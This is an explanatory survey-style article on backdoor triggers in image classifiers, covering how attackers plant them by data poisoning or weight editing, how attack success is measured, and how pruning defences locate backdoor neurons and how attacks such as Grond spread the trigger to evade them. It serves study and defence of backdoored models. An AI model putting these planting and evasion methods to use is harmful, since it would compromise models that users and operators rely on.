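# Backdoor triggers in image classifiers: whether they are stable properties of a trained model

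## What is a backdoor trigger, and what would make it a stable property of a model?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. A backdoored model handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. Some researchers say "trojan" instead of "backdoor". The first published attacks, in 2017, were on image classifiers, and much of the experimental work still uses image classifiers.

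Planting a backdoor changes the model, so something in the model must correspond to the trigger. Researchers disagree about whether that something is a lasting structure that many different patterns can set off or a narrow association with one pattern, left over from one training run.

### How an image classifier works

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A standard dataset for training and testing classifiers is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (cat, dog, truck, deer and so on) collected by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier's input is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers train on 50,000 of the photographs and hold back 10,000 for testing, 1,000 from each class.

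Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed operation such as replacing every negative result with zero. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in backdoor research, the layers slide small grids of weights across the image. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The last layer gives one score per class. A teaching example from Stanford's computer vision course classifies CIFAR-10 images with 17 layers and 7,000 parameters, most of them weights, while the networks in backdoor experiments usually have millions of parameters.

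Training sets the model's weights, which often start out random. A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the training labels, and the training program repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure includes no definition of a cat, so the model can lower the loss by using any pattern in the training images that predicts the label. That includes a pattern that an attacker added, for instance by stamping a small square on some of the images and changing their labels.

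A classifier's weights stay the same from one image to the next, but its activations, the numbers that a layer outputs, depend on the image. In ResNet-18, a network that many backdoor studies use, the layer before the last outputs 512 activations per image. These can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the network's feature space at that layer. Researchers write the classifier as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where the feature extractor φ turns the image x into a point and the classifier head g assigns a class to that point. The head divides feature space into zones, one for each class. A change to the image alters the answer only if it moves the point into another zone, which depends little on how striking the change looks to a person.

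### The trigger and how to measure its effect

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger as a function π that turns an image x into an altered image π(x) and meets two conditions. The altered image must stay close to the original, d(π(x), x) ≤ ε₁, where d is some measure of distance. The classifier f must also almost always assign it the attacker's target class y_t, P(f(π(x)) = y_t) ≥ 1 − ε₂. Both ε₁ and ε₂ are small. One simple trigger blends a fixed picture τ into every image: π(x) = (1 − α)x + ατ. When α is small, τ is only faintly visible, and no pixel changes by more than the fraction α of the brightness range. Other triggers are small patches, colour filters or a slight warping of the whole image.

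These two conditions don't specify where the response came from, so a pattern that happened to work on a model nobody had tampered with would meet both. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. It describes a trojaned model as one in which somebody trained the response into the network. The backdoor is this trained response in the model, and the trigger is the pattern in the image that produces it.

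Two figures describe a backdoored classifier. The first, clean accuracy, is the share of ordinary test images that it labels correctly, and a careful attacker barely changes it. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), a clean ResNet-18 reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and a backdoored one reached 94.5%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that the backdoored model sent every triggered image to the target class.

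The other figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. For example, 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images show deer. If deer is the target class, these images are excluded because the model should label them as deer even without the trigger. If the model labels 8,730 of the other 9,000 as deer when the trigger is added, the ASR is 8,730 / 9,000, or 97%.

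Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, leave out target-class images in this way, while Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, divide by the whole triggered test set. The choice hardly matters for a strong backdoor, but it matters a great deal for a clean model. Suppose a clean model, with or without the trigger, recognises 950 of the 1,000 deer and mistakes 50 of the other images for deer, and the backdoored model labels all 1,000 deer correctly when they carry the trigger.

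| Model | ASR without target-class images | ASR with target-class images |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8,730 of 9,000 = 97.0% | 9,730 of 10,000 = 97.3% |
| Clean | 50 of 9,000 = 0.6% | 1,000 of 10,000 = 10.0% |

A remaining ASR of 10% on a repaired CIFAR-10 model may mean that the backdoor is gone or that 900 images are still misclassified as the target class, depending on whether the count includes images that already belong to that class. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested clean models on images with triggers and got an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on a hundred-class dataset and 0.5% on a two-hundred-class one. These figures match the target class's share of the images in each dataset, as one would expect if the count included them.

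Even when target-class images are excluded, the baseline attack success rate (ASR) is slightly above zero because clean models confuse similar classes. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a model trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats but only 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. An ASR of 6% would therefore be ordinary error for the dogs but a sign of tampering for the trucks.

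### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An attacker can fool a classifier without planting a backdoor by using an adversarial example, an image changed slightly, by optimisation against an already trained model, so that the model misclassifies it. To push an image x towards a class y_t, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises the loss L(f(x + δ), y_t) of the model f while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. In practice, a program computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make y_t more probable, changes the values slightly in those directions, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats.

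The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Abad, Franch and colleagues also tried 16/255 and 32/255, the latter nearly 13% of the range. Success at a large budget is weaker evidence of a special weakness in the model, since a large enough change can make a model put almost any image in any class. Triggers often exceed such limits. The patch in the experiments by Tajalli and colleagues changed only a few pixels, but it changed the strongest one by about 81% of the brightness range.

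Backdoors and adversarial examples differ mainly in how they arise. An attacker plants a backdoor in the model, and a single pattern can then trigger it on thousands of images, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness found in a finished model, usually through a new optimisation for each image. Universal perturbations blur this distinction because each is a single fixed change that misleads a model on most images, yet an attacker can find one without planting anything.

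Reese and colleagues point out that when a patch causes strong misclassification, the cause could be a trojan or an adversarial example. Their test team tried to make the two easier to distinguish by building models that resisted adversarial examples and had high clean accuracy. The detection teams still had false alarms throughout the programme, many of which turned out to be ordinary misclassification errors.

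### The pattern and the mechanism

Much of the disagreement about backdoors comes from using one word for both the pattern in the image and the mechanism in the network that turns that pattern into the target class. Suppose a defender discovers the trigger, stamps it on a set of correctly labeled images and trains the model further until the stamp has no effect. The low ASR for the original trigger doesn't show whether the mechanism is gone, as Riaz and Yu also argue. Two networks that start from different random weights may also process the same planted square through different internal mechanisms.

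Measurements support distinguishing a trigger from its backdoor, because how visible a trigger is gives little idea of how visible its backdoor will be inside the model. Tajalli and colleagues planted backdoors with ten attacks on four datasets and measured how conspicuous each backdoor was in the image, in feature space and in the weights, across 76 combinations of settings. Measures of the same kind tended to agree. Those that compare images had an average rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 means the same ordering of attacks and 0 means no relation. The average was −0.24 between image and weight measures and −0.11 between image and feature-space measures, and both 95% intervals include zero.

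### What "stable" could mean

A backdoor can be stable in some respects and not in others. Six questions separate them, and experiments can address each one.

- *Does one trigger work on most images?* ASR answers this for the planted pattern, but attackers can decide against it. Some triggers differ from image to image. Reese and colleagues built models in which the trigger worked only on one class, only in one part of the picture or only in one colour. Among patterns that nobody planted, Abad, Franch and colleagues regard a single one that works across many images and models as the strongest possible evidence of a stable weakness. They built theirs for one image at a time.

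- *Does the mechanism sit in identifiable neurons, layers or directions?* A direction here means a typical displacement in feature space, the way the trigger tends to move an image's point. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, some attacks write the trigger's effect into particular weights or a small subnetwork, and others spread it across layers. Tajalli and colleagues tested examples near both ends. One attack puts the backdoor into a single channel (one filter's output) per layer. Another, which its designers built to leave the weights unremarkable, produced a CIFAR-10 model whose most influential channel had less influence than that of a clean model.

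- *Do other patterns activate it?* Published ASR figures seldom help, because most researchers test with the trigger they trained with, as *Lilith* (2026) also notes. A positive result needs care as well. An adversarial search can often reach the target class in a clean model, so the experimenter has to show that the new pattern takes the same internal route as the planted one.

- *Does it outlast further training?* Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, write that backdoors persist throughout a model's lifetime. That is true of a model whose weights nobody touches. Owners do touch them, by training further on their own data or by deliberate repair, and survival then has to be measured. The review also found that over 73% of defences had their tests on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so most of what researchers know about survival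 comes from small, easy images.

- *Is it absent from comparable clean models?* If a clean model has an equally exploitable weakness, planting added little. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that come from shortcuts in ordinary training data, such as a model that always associates cows with grass. Stamping the attacker's trigger on a clean model, the usual control, shows only that this one pattern has no effect there. Some other pattern might.

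- *Does it recur when training is repeated?* Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with four more random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and other chance elements of training. For three attacks the ASR moved by less than half a percentage point. For the fourth, which warps the image, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Two measures of how strongly single channels take part varied by about 17% between runs, so the behaviour of the three steady attacks was more repeatable than those traces of it inside the network.

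The question about retraining concerns the data, the trigger and the training procedure, while the other five concern a single trained model. A backdoor might end up in different channels on every training run and still be stable within each of the resulting networks.

### Two views of what the trigger leaves behind

On one view, defended by Abad, Franch and colleagues, planting a backdoor creates a region in the model's feature space that many patterns can lead into, and that remains after a defender has neutralised the original trigger. They compare the network to a hash function, which compresses a huge range of inputs into a small range of outputs. Designers of cryptographic hash functions try to prevent two inputs from producing the same output, but nobody does this for a backdoor.

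The opposing view, which they call trigger-centric and find in most existing defences, ties the backdoor to its trigger. According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), the model learns the trigger during training as a strong feature of the target label, much as it might learn antlers as a feature of deer. If the backdoor is only that association, breaking it should remove the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) estimated how much each training image influences the model's output on other images. Poisoned images generally influenced other poisoned images more than they influenced clean ones, which gives some support to the view that a backdoor consists of one pattern and its label. But the comparison covered only clean images and images with the planted trigger, so it doesn't show what a different pattern would do.

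Both views can be partly right. Training may teach a network exactly one association, yet the feature extractor, which reduces 3,072 numbers to 512, may still map quite different patterns to the same place in feature space. The association would then be a by-product of one training run, while the place it leads to would be a property of the model. The answer may also depend on the attack, since a backdoor that someone writes directly into one channel per layer may not be the same kind of thing as one that a network learns from a couple of thousand slightly warped photographs.

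## How is a trigger planted in an image classifier?

An attacker usually plants a trigger by data poisoning, which means altering some of the images that a classifier will learn from. The classifier then trains normally. A more powerful attacker runs the whole training process, for instance as a hired training service, and can change the loss function or the weights as well as the images. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, describes these two settings as the main ones in the literature. They also provide different evidence, because when the attacker changes only the images, normal training produces the backdoor.

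### A stamped patch and a false label

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the attack that most later ones build on. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped a small pattern on the copies, gave them a label they chose, and trained the network on the enlarged set. Their simplest experiment used the handwritten digits of MNIST and a standard network that classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in ordinary MNIST images.

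The attack covered all 90 pairs of digits, so that a 7 with the pixel was labelled 2 in one run and 3 in another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the label the attackers wanted. In a harder version, the pixel raised every digit's label by one, so that a triggered 3 became a 4. The network gave the shifted label for more than 99% of triggered digits, and its average clean error was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the untampered network. This backdoor can't work by pushing every image towards one class, because the network must still recognise the digit to give the shifted label.

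Gu and colleagues also attacked a network that recognises US traffic signs. They added a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. All three networks, one for each trigger, misread more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and one misread a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the untampered network. But in the network trained with the bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

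### Why training picks up the patch

Training on poisoned data minimises the sum of two losses, one over the clean images x_i with their true labels y_i and one over the poisoned images π(x_j) with the target label y_t:

Σ L(f(x_i), y_i) + Σ L(f(π(x_j)), y_t)

Suppose one poisoned image is a truck with a patch and the label "deer". The training program can lower the loss on this image by making truck-like shapes count towards deer, but that would raise the loss on the nearly 5,000 clean trucks in the CIFAR-10 training set. It can also make the patch count towards deer, which doesn't raise the loss on clean images because none of them has the patch. Poisoned frogs and ships also strengthen the link between the patch and deer, but their other effects on the weights differ, so the influence of the patch builds up over many small steps. Clean accuracy hardly changes because units that respond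 only to the patch have zero output on ordinary images.

On this account, a trigger has to differ from what clean images already contain. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues found in 2023 that white patches worked as triggers in the corners of MNIST images, while black patches had little effect because those corners are already black.

A network doesn't always learn the patch early or gradually. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) studied attacks that can target every class ("universal" in the title means this, not universal perturbations). They used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. As a baseline, they gave each class its own random patch of coloured squares. With 2,000 poisoned images, two per patch, the average ASR was 0.1%, no better than guessing. With 5,000 it was 2.1%, and with 8,000 it was 100%. The network learned these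 patches only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit (fit peculiarities of individual training images), so stopping earlier would have left almost no backdoor.

Schneider and colleagues then designed patches so that classes with similar features had similar patterns. The network learned these gradually, and 2,000 poisoned images were enough for an ASR of 80.1%. The network therefore seemed to memorise arbitrary patches, but to learn patches tied to the structure of the classes more like ordinary visual features. Both kinds of patch produced working backdoors, so a high ASR can result from either kind of learning.

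### What the network has to detect

Later attacks keep the false association but change what the network must recognise. This also changes whether the trigger has a specific location in the image.

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues examined fixed-patch triggers with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that most affected a prediction. In backdoored ResNet and VGG networks, the hot region moved to the patch whenever the patch was present. On clean images, the maps looked like those of a clean network.

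*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the blended trigger, a fixed picture mixed faintly into the photograph, for attacks on face recognition. About 50 poisoned images, added to a training set of around 600,000, gave an ASR above 90%, although the attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the data. When the picture covers the whole image, the network has to detect it by adding up slight brightness changes across many pixels, which seems harder to learn than a trigger in one corner. In the ImageNet experiments, 8,000 poisoned images gave a perfect ASR with random patches but only 0.1% with random blended patterns.

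A warping trigger has no fixed pixel values. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) shifted the existing pixels of each image slightly. They chose random displacements at the 16 points of a coarse grid, interpolated smoothly between them, and applied the same displacements to every triggered image. The resulting pixel changes depend on the image, because shifting an edge changes many more pixel values than shifting a patch of plain sky. With 10% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned, their network reached a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55%. Its heat maps looked like those of a clean model, with no hot spot to reveal the trigger.

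In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained the classifier together with a second network, the generator, which produces a different trigger pattern for each image. During training, they also put patterns made for one image onto another and kept the correct labels, so that the classifier learned to respond only when pattern and image matched. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.32%, and the classifier still labelled 88.16% of images correctly when they carried another image's pattern. The trigger depends on both the image and the pattern, so a pattern copied from one image to another usually doesn't activate the backdoor.

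In that experiment, Nguyen and Tran had to add a term to the loss that rewards the generator for producing different patterns for different images. Without it, they report, the generator converges to one uniform pattern for all images, so a single shared pattern is apparently the easiest backdoor to learn.

Clean-label poisoning changes the training images but not their labels. The attacker alters pictures that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the labels finds no mistakes. Stamping a patch on deer labelled "deer" is a weak attack, because the network can learn to classify those images from the deer without relying much on the patch. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) explains that Turner and colleagues, who pioneered the approach, solved this by disturbing the natural features of the target-class images before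 adding the trigger, so that the network had to rely on the trigger. In other versions, the attacker optimises the trigger pattern to carry strong features of the target class, which makes it similar to a universal perturbation.

Dao and colleagues left the trigger out of the training images altogether. Their triggers were physical objects, such as sunglasses on a person's face. They altered some of the target person's photographs by up to 16/255 per pixel, so that training on them had a similar effect to training on pictures of somebody else wearing the sunglasses. With 10% of the target person's photographs altered, the best method achieved an ASR between 97.8% and 100% on five pairs of people. Here ASR covers only pictures of the one person the attacker wants misidentified. When the trigger was a tennis ball next to a cat, the same method reached only 10.3% to 36.3%. For one of the five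 pairs, sunglasses misled the model 26.2% of the time even without poisoned images, so some of that backdoor occurred naturally.

Tajalli and colleagues ran several of these attacks on the same network, ResNet-18. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. The ASR evidently excludes images already in the target class, since one failed attack on Imagenette reached only 0.6%.

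| Attack | What triggered images share | CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned | Imagenette, 5% poisoned | Imagenette, 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A patch in a fixed place | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Blended | A faint pattern over the image | 99.8% | 98.9% | 73.5% |
| WaNet | A slight warp | 98.5% | 97.2% | 61.0% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | An optimised pattern | 100% | 86.1% | 13.6% |

When many images are poisoned, nearly all the attacks work and the type of trigger hardly matters, but when few are, the easily located patch works best. The clean-label figures need caution because all the altered images must come from the target class, so poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 means altering about half of that class.

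### Backdoors that need no poisoned images

An attacker who controls the finished model can plant a backdoor by changing its weights directly, a possibility Gu and colleagues allowed for in 2017. DFBA, a recent example that Tajalli and colleagues tested, alters one channel per layer and uses no training data. Its attack success rate was 100% on all four datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

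An edited backdoor shows that an ordinary network can contain a dedicated trigger detector with a small loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that training would build such a detector or make it so compact, because DFBA places the detector by design. The same caution applies to backdoors built into the architecture, the network's fixed wiring, as in *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022).

### Size, position, colour and poisoning rate

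Most attack papers use one patch and one poisoning rate, which makes them hard to compare. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues varied these choices systematically, training 11,120 backdoored models and 60 clean ones. They used four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet). The patches were squares with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, placed in one of five positions and coloured in one of three colours. The poisoning rate was 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%, and they ran every combination five times.

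The size of the patch mattered most. In one setting, with 1% of the images poisoned, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack success rate (ASR) on ResNet from 40% to more than 90%, though the larger patch still covered less than 1% of the image's area. In another setting, a similar change raised the ASR on GoogLeNet from about 10% to over 80%. As the rate is calculated here, 10% on a ten-class dataset means that the attack failed. A higher poisoning rate generally raised the ASR too, sometimes by a lot with small patches, but it made almost no difference with the largest ones.

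No trigger position or colour was best in every case. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches worked in the corners and mostly failed in the middle, while the reverse was true on Tiny-ImageNet. The researchers suggest that this is because the objects in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are centred and those in Tiny-ImageNet often aren't. Planting the trigger lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in almost every case, and the largest drop was about two points, for ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet.

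These findings come from transfer learning, in which someone takes a network trained on another dataset and retrains only part of it. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues kept most layers frozen. A frozen layer can pass on only what it already responds to, so the experiments partly measure whether an existing network responds to a small square. AlexNet had an ASR near zero when they retrained only its last layer, and it began to learn the backdoor only when they unfroze its other late layers. The two subtler attacks they tried were less successful than patches. At a 2% poisoning rate, patches reached 99%, a method that adds invisible noise to each image reached 90%, and WaNet reached at most 59%. The researchers conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when training starts from scratch.

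A larger patch or a higher poisoning rate does not always make an attack stronger. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) tested patches on models that sort images into groups without labels. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels cut the models' accuracy from 89.0% to 73.3%, while one of 60 by 60 cut it only to 79.4%, perhaps because the larger patch covered too much of the picture. Tajalli and colleagues found that Adap-Patch, an attack designed to make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones in feature space, had an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3% but only 30.1% at 5%.

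### How exactly the model learns the pattern

Many rules can fit the same poisoned images. If the patch is always in the bottom right corner, the network could learn to respond to it anywhere or only in that corner. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found that the CIFAR-10 classifiers they tested had learned the position along with the patch. They planted a 3-by-3 black and grey square as the trigger, then moved it at test time. Shifting it by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate, measured on images outside the target class, from 100% to below 50%. Mirroring the whole image instead cut the rate to about 1%.

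The trigger's grey pixels had a value of 128. Lowering that value made the attack success rate fall sharply, but raising it as far as 255 had no effect. The classifier seems to have learned a rule closer to "at least this bright" than to "exactly this pattern". That is plausible for a network built from weighted sums, in which a brighter patch produces a stronger response.

WaNet shows that a network can also learn a different trigger from the one the attacker intended, even when the intended trigger has a high ASR. Nguyen and Tran first trained only on clean and warped images, and both clean accuracy and ASR were high. They then applied trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small pattern that sends images to the target class, and found a few scattered points. The network had learned small pixel-level side effects of the warping instead of the warp itself. They therefore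 added training images with different, random warps and the correct labels. The scattered points then disappeared from the inverted pattern, and the network classified 93.55% of randomly warped images correctly.

Counterexamples of this kind narrow the range of inputs that activate the backdoor, while varied poisoned examples widen it. When Li and colleagues randomly transformed the poisoned images before training on them, the backdoor became much more robust to changes in the trigger. Random transformations may also explain why WaNet's subtle warp still had a 96% ASR when Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. Their training procedure had included random cropping and rotation.

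Tolerance also depends on the kind of change. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested models with five different backdoors on images damaged in 15 common ways, each at five levels of severity. Accuracy on clean images declined in much the same way under most types of damage. For triggered images, some types left the ASR high and others destroyed it. A backdoor's response to one change, such as mirroring, is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to noise or blur.

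It is harder to predict what will activate a backdoor planted with a physical trigger. In Chen and colleagues' main example, a particular pair of reading glasses activates the backdoor on different people and from different angles, but another pair doesn't. Dao and colleagues used poisoned photographs that carried features of the trigger object rather than a fixed pattern, and found that unintended objects sometimes also caused the classifier to assign images to the target class.

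*Lilith*, published in July 2026, studies an attacker who plants one trigger in the victim's training data and later uses variants that never appeared there. The argument that these variants can work is based on distances in feature space. Let γ be the lead of the target class's score over the next highest score, measured at the centre of the points where triggered images land. Suppose that no score changes by more than L per unit of distance in that neighbourhood. At a distance r from the centre, the target score has dropped by at most Lr and any other score has risen by at most Lr, so the target class still has the highest score if 2Lr < γ. Any pattern that keeps images within γ/(2L) of the centre will therefore work, whether or not it looks like the original trigger.

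The experiments fit this. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, the trained trigger had an ASR of 99.5%. Variants designed to land near it in feature space averaged 97.1%. Variants drawn at random from the same restricted family of patterns averaged 75.0%, or 93.5% counting only those that landed close to the trained trigger in a stand-in model. Patterns from outside the family scored 10.1%. *Lilith* treats 10.1% as chance level, which is right only if the count includes images already in the target class, but its own definition excludes them.

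The trained trigger in these experiments was optimised so that triggered images would form a tight cluster well inside the target class's zone. When its designers tested earlier attacks on unseen variants of those attacks' triggers, most lost more of their success than *Lilith* did. An attacker can thus build a wide tolerance into a backdoor through the choice of training trigger. The 3-by-3 square that failed after moving three pixels was not optimised in this way.

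## Where inside the network is the backdoor?

How far a trigger can vary and still work depends on how the network processes it. A defender could delete the units that detect the trigger and leave the rest of the network alone if there are only a few of them, but not if the whole network takes part. Researchers have looked for backdoors in single neurons, particular layers and directions in feature space.

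Some evidence comes from observing which parts of a network respond when the trigger appears. But a part can respond to the trigger without affecting the network's answer, so better evidence comes from altering or deleting those parts and measuring whether the attack success rate (ASR) falls while clean accuracy stays about the same.

### Neurons that stay idle on clean images

Backdoor researchers usually treat a whole channel of a convolutional network as one neuron. Pruning a neuron means deleting it, typically by setting its weights to zero. Engineers already pruned networks to make them faster, and they knew they could delete many neurons without losing much accuracy.

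Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used pruning as a defence against backdoors in *Fine-Pruning*. They reproduced three backdoors: a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, a speech recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. In the last convolutional layer of the face network, some neurons were almost inactive on clean images but strongly active on triggered ones. The defence therefore runs clean data through the network, records each neuron's average activation in that layer, and prunes neurons from the least active upwards until clean accuracy drops by more than 4%.

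Pruning cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces and from 77% to 13% for speech. For traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success, it fell from 98% to 35%. In all three networks the ASR stayed high until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, then collapsed. The experiment shows that the backdoor neurons were among those idle on clean images. It doesn't show how many there were, because many of the neurons pruned first responded to neither clean nor triggered images.

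A backdoor does not need idle neurons either. Liu and colleagues trained another face network so that clean and triggered images used the same small set of neurons, while about 84% of the layer stayed idle for both. Pruning this network cut clean accuracy to below 23% before the attack success rate fell. The two kinds of image can share neurons because a neuron's output can be any non-negative number, so a backdoor can depend on how large the output is rather than on whether the neuron is active.

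### Neurons that are unusually sensitive

Later methods look for neurons that easily cause errors when perturbed. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, adapted the idea of an adversarial example by perturbing the network instead of the image. They replaced s + b, a neuron's weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, with (1 + δ)s + (1 + ξ)b, and searched for the values of δ and ξ between −0.4 and 0.4 that most reduced accuracy on clean images.

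Suppose a backdoor neuron has a weighted input s = 1.0 and a bias b = −1.2 on a clean image. The total is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. If a perturbation multiplies s by 1 + δ and b by 1 + ξ, with δ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.4, the total becomes 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, and the neuron is active although the image has no trigger. The experimental results were consistent with this explanation. Perturbed backdoored models made more errors than a perturbed clean model, and most of those errors were predictions of the backdoor's target class, whereas the clean model drifted towards an unrelated class.

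To find the neurons responsible, Wu and Wang gave every neuron in the network a multiplier between 0 and 1. They adjusted the multipliers so that the network stayed accurate on clean images both with and without the worst perturbation, then pruned every neuron whose multiplier fell below 0.2. For a ResNet-18, 500 clean images were enough because the method tunes only 4,810 multipliers, one per neuron, rather than about 11 million weights.

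Pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% for five of six attacks on CIFAR-10 and to 4.0% for the sixth, counting only images from outside the target class. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. For the blended trigger, the method pruned 233 neurons, just under 5% of the network, and the ASR dropped from 100% to 0.5%.

The layer mattered as well. In a small network for MNIST digits, pruning two neurons in the second layer reduced the ASR to 0.4%. Pruning 150 neurons in a later, fully connected layer left it at 4.4% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.5%. The backdoor in this network was much easier to remove at the earlier layer, where it depended on only a few neurons.

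The method doesn't identify one exact set of backdoor neurons. When Wu and Wang used ten steps instead of one to search for damaging perturbations, they pruned 296 neurons in the blended model, but the attack still succeeded 31.3% of the time. The stronger search had also made many neurons unrelated to the backdoor look sensitive.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measured sensitivity from the weights alone. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds for all pairs of inputs, so it limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. A channel that turns a small patch into a large response should have a high one. For channel k in layer l, the constant is at most

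‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) ⋯ σ(W_{l−1})

where w_k holds the channel's own weights and σ(W) is the largest factor by which the weight matrix W of an earlier layer can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so a defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. The method prunes any channel whose value lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations above its layer's average.

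Zheng and colleagues checked this measure against the trigger-activated change, the average difference between a channel's output on an image with the trigger and on the same image without it. Calculating the change requires knowing the trigger, but the result shows directly which channels respond. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch, the two measures correlated strongly, and most channels with an extreme response to the trigger also had extreme weights.

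### Where pruning fails

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four pruning methods on twelve published attacks. In most of the backdoored ResNet-18 networks, adding the trigger changed some of the 512 channels they examined far more than it changed any channel of a clean network. Each attack's ASR fell below 60% under at least one pruning method, but no method worked on all twelve. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 for some of these attacks and for Grond, a thirteenth attack that the same researchers designed.

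| Attack (5% poisoned, except DFBA) | No pruning | Idle neurons, then fine-tuning | Perturbation-sensitive neurons | Channels with large weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% |
| Blended | 100% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| WaNet (warp) | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 99.6% | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 95.5% | 67.7% | 99.6% |
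| DFBA (edited weights) | 100% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 87.9% |

Adap-Blend is the blended counterpart of Adap-Patch, which hides poisoned images among clean ones in feature space. Grond goes further by keeping any channel from standing out in its weights throughout training, so the network has to spread its response to the trigger over many channels. Its attack success rate stayed between 84% and 99.7% across three poisoning rates and all four pruning methods. An ordinary network can therefore contain a backdoor that doesn't depend on any small set of neurons.

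Pruning can remove a backdoor in one setting and fail against the same attack in another. Pruning channels with large weights cut WaNet's attack success rate (ASR) from 99.4% to 2.1% on CIFAR-10, but only from 99.97% to 99.78% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Results also vary between laboratories. Removing idle neurons and fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 left BadNets with an ASR of 5.3% in Wu and Wang's experiments and 71.7% in those of Xu and colleagues.

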